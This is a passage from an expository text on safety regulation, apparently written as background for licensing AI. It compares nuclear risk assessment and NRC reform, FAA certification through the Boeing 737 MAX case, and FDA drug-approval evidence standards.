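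The committee's first draft of the goals, in 1980, also treated one huge accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. It proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent to each accident's deaths, this makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count as roughly 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that kill one person each still count as 1,000. The 1986 goals have no such weighting. They limit the risk to an average person near the plant, which is a poor measure of a catastrophe that reaches far beyond the plant.

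### How engineers estimate the risk

These numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply that frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail to deal with it. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first full study of this kind for American reactors.

An event tree lays out the possible sequences of events. As an example with invented figures, suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and then needs a backup generator to run its cooling pumps. It has two generators, A and B, and each fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core melts.

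| What happens after outside power fails | Times per year if the generators fail independently | Times per year if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.099 |
| A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

In the middle column, a meltdown occurs once in 100,000 years, a tenth of the NRC's target frequency. That figure holds only if generators A and B fail independently. Two generators of the same model may share a design fault, a tank of contaminated fuel or a careless mechanic, any of which could disable both.

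Suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the chance that both fail for separate reasons is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total chance that both fail is therefore about 0.00108. With 0.1 power cuts a year, both would fail during a power cut 0.000108 times a year, or about once in 9,000 years. The risk is now eleven times higher and no longer meets the target, even though each generator is as reliable as before.

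A third generator of the same kind would barely help. It would cut the risk a hundredfold, to once in 10 million years, if failures were independent, but the risk stays at about once in 10,000 years if the shared cause disables all three. A different sort of backup, such as a cooling pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, would help more, as would a generator in another building on higher ground.

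At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a shared cause disabled nearly all the backups. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment stood in basements. Only one of 13 generators kept working, and three cores melted over the next few days. An analyst who had multiplied the generators' individual failure rates would have put the chance of losing 12 together at practically zero.

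Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was licensed when a tsunami struck it in 2011. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the height the plant's defences were designed for, but managers commissioned further study instead of acting. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not make the company act. Licensing did not prevent the accident because the approval rested on an outdated estimate of the hazard. In 2012 the NRC responded by ordering American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and protect them from floods and earthquakes.

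Fukushima also exposed a gap in the American goals, which count only deaths. No one died of acute radiation sickness, but about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In 1980, the advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but did not propose a limit on such losses.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019) criticizes plants' risk assessments because they tend to assume that equipment meets its specifications and does not wear out, even though owners report many violations and design errors to the NRC every year. This is a strong reason to distrust the final risk estimate, but a weaker reason not to do the assessment, which can reveal that two supposedly separate systems depend on the same pipe. Engineers can also check part of their work, because operators regularly test emergency generators and record each failure. AI developers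 mostly lack such records for the failures they fear.

### Time, money and the charge of overregulation

NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour applying to certify one design, according to Dave and colleagues. They estimate that a baseline review of an advanced reactor costs $89 million and takes 42 months. The NRC has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and charges about $318 per hour of professional time.

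Some of the delay comes from the NRC. Its staff and NuScale spent time arguing about whether certain events were "credible" enough to need a safeguard, because no rule defined the word. The agency also took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023. But NuScale was still changing its design during the review, including valves in the emergency cooling system, and engineers on both sides had to revisit finished work after each change. A company that wanted a safe reactor would have had to pay for much of this engineering even without a regulator.

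In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blamed the NRC for the nuclear industry's decline. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that the NRC's hourly fees reward slow reviews, and that the agency guards against remote risks without considering the downsides of having less nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels.

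Companies often stopped building reactors for reasons other than licensing. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and many projects ran far over budget. More recent licences are better evidence of this. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC approved combined licences for 14 large reactors at eight sites. Utilities finished two of them, both at Vogtle, years late and at more than twice the original budget. The owners of two more in South Carolina abandoned them half-built in 2017, and nobody started building the other ten.

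The NRC had approved those ten reactors, so refusal cannot explain why they do not exist. The regulator may still be partly to blame. New requirements in the 1970s and after Three Mile Island forced companies to rebuild parts of unfinished plants, and the expected cost of a review may have discouraged smaller companies from applying, which a count of licences would not show. Slow licensing plausibly hurt an already weak industry, but the record does not support treating it as the main cause of that weakness.

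### Executive Order 14300 and the new rules

Trump's order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months of the first required step, and on applications to keep an existing reactor running within a year. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge, so the agency loses income if a review takes too long. Previously the applicant bore nearly the whole cost of a slow review.

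The order also directed the NRC to cut staff overall, weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and reconsider the assumption that the risk of harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. It gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations.

In March 2026 the agency still expected to meet that date, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. It did finish some of the work, including an October rule that lets companies support an application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences in design or site that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

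Another October rule speeds up hearings. The judges used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, but will now start once they accept an objection as worth hearing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the aim is to resolve most cases in about a year. The standards for getting a licence stay the same.

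In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency used a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes it considers uncontroversial. That label fits poorly here, because the change limits an independent safety review. The committee's chairman supported the change, and a familiar design probably needs less scrutiny than a new one, but someone now has to decide which designs are familiar before the committee looks at them.

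The biggest changes will miss the deadline. POWER's *Executive Order 14300* describes a 553-page proposal, issued on 1 July 2026, to rewrite the core rules on how companies site, license, build and run reactors. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the date for the final version. Fourteen other rules under the order, including those on radiation protection and very small reactors, also had final dates in 2027.

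The deadline is for a decision, and the NRC can still refuse an application. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) that staff would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence, partly by requiring White House approval for its regulatory changes. Nieh rejected this and said that the NRC still made its own decisions. When an application is incomplete near the deadline, staff will have to choose between refusing it, losing fees and accepting weaker evidence.

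### The industry's own inspectors

American utilities also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It was in their interest to do so, because a second accident at any of their plants could have turned the public against all of them.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, reviews maintenance and training, and compares them with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the result with the company's chief executive. The grades are not public, but the heads of the other utilities learn them, which embarrasses the company with the lowest grade. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

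INPO's reviews differ from human-rights due diligence because people outside the company judge its work, and they know that work well enough to notice bad habits that written procedures do not show. The secrecy is a real drawback, since neighbours cannot check whether the inspectors are too lenient. INPO's defenders reply that plant staff speak more openly when their words will not be published.

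Unplanned automatic shutdowns per American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The NRC tightened its own rules and inspections over the same period, so nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO produced.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needed the regulator behind it. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and by early 1988 the chairman and the president were both leaving. The company could tolerate poor ratings from INPO while the reactors were earning money, but it could not restart them until the NRC agreed, which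 it did in 1989.

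## How aircraft designs are certified

Airliners, like reactors, need government approval before they enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf.

### Three certificates

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A production certificate lets the company build copies of that design, and FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency audits the company's quality system before issuing one. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in safe operating condition.

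Most of the argument about safety takes place before the FAA issues the type certificate. The company briefs the FAA on its planned aircraft, and the two agree on which rules the design must meet. The company also writes plans for showing compliance with each rule by calculation, ground test, simulator or flight test. The FAA publishes methods it will accept. A company may propose a different one, but it would be wise to get the FAA's agreement early. Disputes like the one between NuScale and the nuclear regulator over the word "credible" can still arise, but the company and the FAA can settle many of them before the expensive work begins.

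A company that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. It has to reassess the parts it changes and whatever those changes affect, but the rest of the aircraft can stay under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the 12th variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The rules that applied to it came from various years in between.

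### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

The rule known as 14 CFR 25.1309 covers an airliner's equipment and systems. It is mainly a performance standard that limits how often failures may happen. The company lists what could go wrong, classes each "failure condition" by how bad its effects would be, and shows that it is rare enough for its class. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these classes and limits:

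| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
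| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic failure condition. If one broken sensor could bring the aircraft down, the designer normally has to add a backup or change the design, even if the designer can show that the sensor almost never breaks.

### Where one in a billion comes from

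British regulators worked out the catastrophic limit around the time they were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s and 1970s. The calculation has three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its system faults together could cause at most 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, or one in 10 million hours.
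3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours.

The last step is the weakest, because the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was assumed for convenience and nobody had counted them. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, would on average have one accident caused by its systems every million hours, the same as the old rate for accidents of every kind.

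Even 100 conditions at the limit would be too many for a popular aircraft. Suppose 5,000 copies of an airliner each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Over the fleet's 450 million flight hours, a single condition at the limit would probably never occur (0.45 expected occurrences), but 100 of them would cause about 45 crashes. Real fleets crash far less often, so most conditions must be much rarer than the limit allows. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

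### Evidence for a rate that no test can show

To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), a company would have to fly about 3 billion hours without seeing it. A test programme might fly 5,000 hours. If the failure never occurs in that time, the company can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 1,700 hours.

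Engineers instead calculate the small number from larger ones they can measure, using the same kind of probabilistic risk assessment as the nuclear industry. Suppose a crash requires a main part to fail when its backup has already failed without anyone noticing. If the main part fails once in a million hours, and the backup is broken a thousandth of the time, the combination occurs about once in a billion hours. Laboratory tests and experience on other aircraft can support both figures.

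A shared cause would make this calculation wrong, as it did for the reactor's backup generators. Under the FAA's guidance, any group of failures therefore counts as a single failure unless the company can show that they are independent.

Software is harder to assess because it does not wear out at a measurable rate. It fails when somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, and a complex system has too many possible states to test. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the company checks that its requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The checks are stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. They provide evidence of how carefully people worked but do not measure how often the software will fail, so even the one-in-a-billion standard depends partly on an obligation of means.

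The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the company applying for certification may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. Partly for this reason, the FAA describes calculated failure rates in its guidance as a supplement to engineering judgment. A calculated rate below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

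### Engineers who act for the regulator

Manufacturers write the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. But the FAA has only about 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers, along with imported ones. It therefore also delegates some of the review to the manufacturers. For example, the FAA has authorised a unit of employees at Boeing, paid by the company, to represent it in checking whether designs and finished aircraft meet its requirements.

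Delegation has advantages. The people who designed a flight computer understand it better than a visiting official could, and the FAA can save its own specialists for new or dangerous features. But an engineer who reports a problem may delay a project that their own employer is desperate to finish.

### How the 737 MAX passed

In the early 2010s Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new fuel-efficient jet from Airbus. Boeing fitted the 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Its remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

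Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the stabiliser at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of NASA and regulators from ten jurisdictions, describes this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

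Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and kept that classification after the change. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, explains how Boeing reached this judgment. Test pilots in a simulator experienced the stabiliser moving by itself. Boeing assumed that a crew would quickly recognise the problem, pull the nose back up and switch off the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance at the time supported these assumptions.

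But the simulator tests did not include the sensor fault that would activate MCAS. That fault would also set off a false stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. A real crew would therefore face several problems at once, rather than the single one given to the test pilots, and would face them shortly after take-off.

Every later requirement depended on the failure's class. A "major" failure was allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures did not apply to it. The 737 MAX had a sensor on each side that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, that design could not have met the FAA's standard.

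The FAA did not know enough to correct the mistake. House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff, lists several things that Boeing or its authorised employees had failed to pass on:

- One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
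- In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. The employee did not tell the FAA.
- An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots did not know it existed. Yet the law did not require Boeing to share the ten-second result with the FAA. The Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

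That crash came on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

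On 10 March 2019 the same kind of sensor fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, but by then the stabiliser had moved so far that they had to keep pulling hard on the control column to stay level. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

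Certification was formally a licensing system, since Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without the FAA's consent. But Boeing itself made the most important judgment, how dangerous an MCAS failure would be, as it would have under human-rights due diligence. An AI licence modelled on aircraft certification could have the same weakness if developers classified their own hazards and officials checked only the work that followed.

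Critics disagree about how far to blame delegation. The House committee's staff saw a fundamental conflict of interest in it, and the auditor found that the structure did not give Boeing's authorised employees enough independence. The international panel took no position on whether the FAA should delegate, but suggested making the process less bureaucratic so that important information could reach the FAA more easily. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and "undue pressures" on some of Boeing's authorised employees. Abolishing delegation would have removed the conflict of interest, but an FAA engineer who received the same incomplete description of MCAS might well have approved it too.

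### What changed after the crashes

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

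In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The older problem of amended certificates remains, and the auditor still lists its recommendation to update the rule on modified aircraft as open.

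The FAA also took back some of Boeing's delegated powers. It began issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself in 2019, and did the same for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production of the model at 38 a month.

Boeing has since regained most of what it lost. In May 2025 the FAA renewed its general authorisation for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. Their inspections produced similar findings, so Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026, according to the FAA (2026). Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the production cap had risen to 47 a month by then.

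Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing would be lenient with its own factories, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results. It did not test how Boeing assesses new designs, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. The two 737s that crashed had the MCAS software that the FAA had approved.

The FAA has been slower to trust Boeing on design. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas (FAA, 2026). The approval took almost a decade, compared with less than five years for the original MAX, partly because Boeing had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

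### Learning from crashes and near misses

The 737 MAX is an exception to a very good safety record. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights worldwide in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. If an average flight lasts at least two hours, that is less than a tenth of the rate the British regulators started from. The January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, was the first major crash of an American passenger airline since 2009.

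Certification is only one reason flying has become safer, because pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance have also improved. Much of the gain in safety comes from studying accidents. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot make rules or issue certificates, so it has no approval of its own to defend when it criticises the FAA. Flight recorders give its investigators detailed data on what the aircraft and crew did.

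After the MAX crashes, recorder data showed that three crews had responded to MCAS in different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider the effect of several alarms at once. In 2024 the FAA advised manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and to change the design if they cannot.

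Confidential reports can reveal a danger before anyone dies. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers. It removes their names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

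The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The captain reported several of the warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or how the crew had stopped them, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

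## How new drugs are approved

A drug company needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new compound to people, and again before it sells the drug. Reactor builders also need permission at two stages, but for a drug the first permission is meant to protect the people in the experiment. A company can find out for certain what a compound does to the human body only by giving it to someone, whereas Boeing could study MCAS in a simulator without endangering anyone.

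### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and the agency decides whether the compound is reasonably safe to test in people (Pew Charitable Trusts, *From Lab Bench to Bedside*, 2014).

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin without express FDA approval 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless it imposes a clinical hold. An ethics committee must approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent. The FDA can also halt a trial that has already begun. When the agency was writing its rules on holds, one commenter wanted holds to take effect only after companies had exhausted their appeals, unless volunteers' safety or rights were at stake.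 The FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue.

Human testing then normally has three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, to learn how the body handles it and which doses are toxic.
- Phase 2 gives it to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose.
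- Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Chance usually decides who gets which, and often neither patients nor doctors know until the end.

If the results look good, the company files a new drug application. The application includes data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. The aviation regulator's engineers had no such way to check Boeing's account of MCAS. FDA inspectors also visit factories and trial sites.

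For most new compounds, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six if the drug could be a major improvement. The company pays a flat fee of more than $4 million, so the agency doesn't earn more from a slow review, unlike a regulator that charges by the hour. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

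To approve a drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works and conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, says that all drugs have adverse effects and that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. A drug that damages the heart can therefore be approved for cancer but not for headaches. The approval covers the uses and doses on the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote those uses.

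Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the company can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 users. If a million people then take the drug, several hundred could still suffer liver failure. Companies must therefore report side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can demand further trials, change the label or withdraw its approval.

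Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm an approved drug can do before it is withdrawn. The FDA approved it in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

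### How the burden of proof moved to the maker

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

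Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to submit evidence to the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

That rule nearly allowed thalidomide onto the American market. Doctors in West Germany and dozens of other countries prescribed this sedative from the late 1950s, often for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs or other severe injuries. In 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. The application was still pending when doctors in Germany and Australia identified the danger in late 1961.

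In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. A drug now stayed off the market if the evidence was weak or the agency did not act. The law also gave the FDA control over human trials.

The thalidomide case supports some of these changes better than others. The drug was an effective sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it, and Kelsey used the old law to keep it off the market. But the case is a good argument for requiring companies to get permission before they test a drug on patients, because the American company had already given the pills to more than 1,000 doctors to hand out, supposedly as research.

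### One trial or two

From the 1960s the FDA usually expected two successful trials, mainly to guard against a drug passing by luck. Companies conventionally design a trial so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of passing. If two trials are independent, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

This calculation assumes that the company reports every trial. If it ran five and reported only the best two, an ineffective drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of passing. The calculation also assumes that the trials do not share a flaw, which is the problem that made two identical generators less reliable than they looked. The FDA draft therefore notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical trials.

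In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner and its head of vaccines and biological drugs announced that the agency would now normally accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body or results from related drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Congress had allowed this since 1997.

Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic but think it applies when companies test inert substances. Researchers now often know which molecule a drug targets and can check whether the drug has the expected effect on it. A second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. Two badly designed trials may also mislead as easily as one. The FDA may still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a weakness.

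The protection that the second trial adds depends on what share of the drugs that reach it work. The table below shows the results for 10,000 hypothetical drugs, assuming that each trial detects an effective drug 80% of the time, a common design target.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Ineffective share of those that pass |
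|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | One | 4,000 | 125 | 3% |
| Half | Two | 3,200 | 3 | 0.1% |
| A tenth | One | 800 | 225 | 22% |
| A tenth | Two | 640 | 6 | 0.9% |

Prasad and Makary's policy looks reasonable in the top half of the table and poor in the bottom half. In every case, a second trial also wrongly rejects a fifth of the effective drugs that passed the first, unless the company pays for larger trials.

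The June 2026 draft guidance is more cautious than the February article. FDA generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence, typically from trials of related drugs or diseases, or a single trial that is "highly persuasive". Where scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly, the agency warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may allow too many false positives. The public had until 22 September to comment, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft does not bind the agency or companies, and its future depends partly on new leaders. Makary resigned in May, and in December the government named the second acting commissioner since then, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*.

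The FDA was already approving many drugs on the basis of a single pivotal trial before the announcement. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the American market in 2020 had only one, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. Many of those drugs treated cancer or rare diseases. AJMC therefore expects the new default to matter most for common diseases, where more people would take a drug that did not work.

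### Approving a bad drug, refusing a good one

Statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. For a given size of trial, reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. As Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the FDA could avoid every Type I error by rejecting every drug. Delaying an effective drug does the same kind of harm as rejecting it, for as long as the delay lasts. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, 10,000 people it would have saved die during a two-year delay.

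In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law made this second kind of harm much worse. Companies introduced about 42 new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated that the number would have stayed near its old level without the law. To test whether the lost drugs would have been mostly useless, he looked at what doctors bought. He reasoned that if the old system had let many ineffective drugs through, doctors would have stopped using them after seeing that they didn't work. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

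Peltzman's critics had two good replies. One was that something besides the law was reducing the supply of new drugs. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. On those figures, regulation probably did real damage but was not the only cause of the decline.

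The other reply was that doctors are poor judges of whether a drug works. If a heart drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, a doctor with 50 patients would expect to see one fewer death, which could easily be chance. The 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs that it had cleared earlier on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective for their claimed uses, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades. This is strong evidence against Peltzman's assumption that the market would drive out ineffective drugs.

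Later critics focused on the FDA's incentives. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers report the victims of a bad drug and blame the agency, while people who die waiting for a good one end up in an "invisible graveyard". This asymmetry is real, but it can change. People with AIDS made the harm from delay very visible in 1988, when about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

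Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to calculate the right balance for each disease. Put simply, they chose the threshold and trial size that minimize this sum:

Expected cost = (chance the drug is ineffective × chance it passes × harm from approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance it fails × harm from rejecting it)

The analysis also included the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and used national data on deaths and disability to estimate how much each disease harms people. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%, because a dying patient loses far more if the regulator rejects a drug that works than by trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was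 between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too loose. In the 2015 version of the paper, the best threshold for cirrhosis of the liver was 16.6%.

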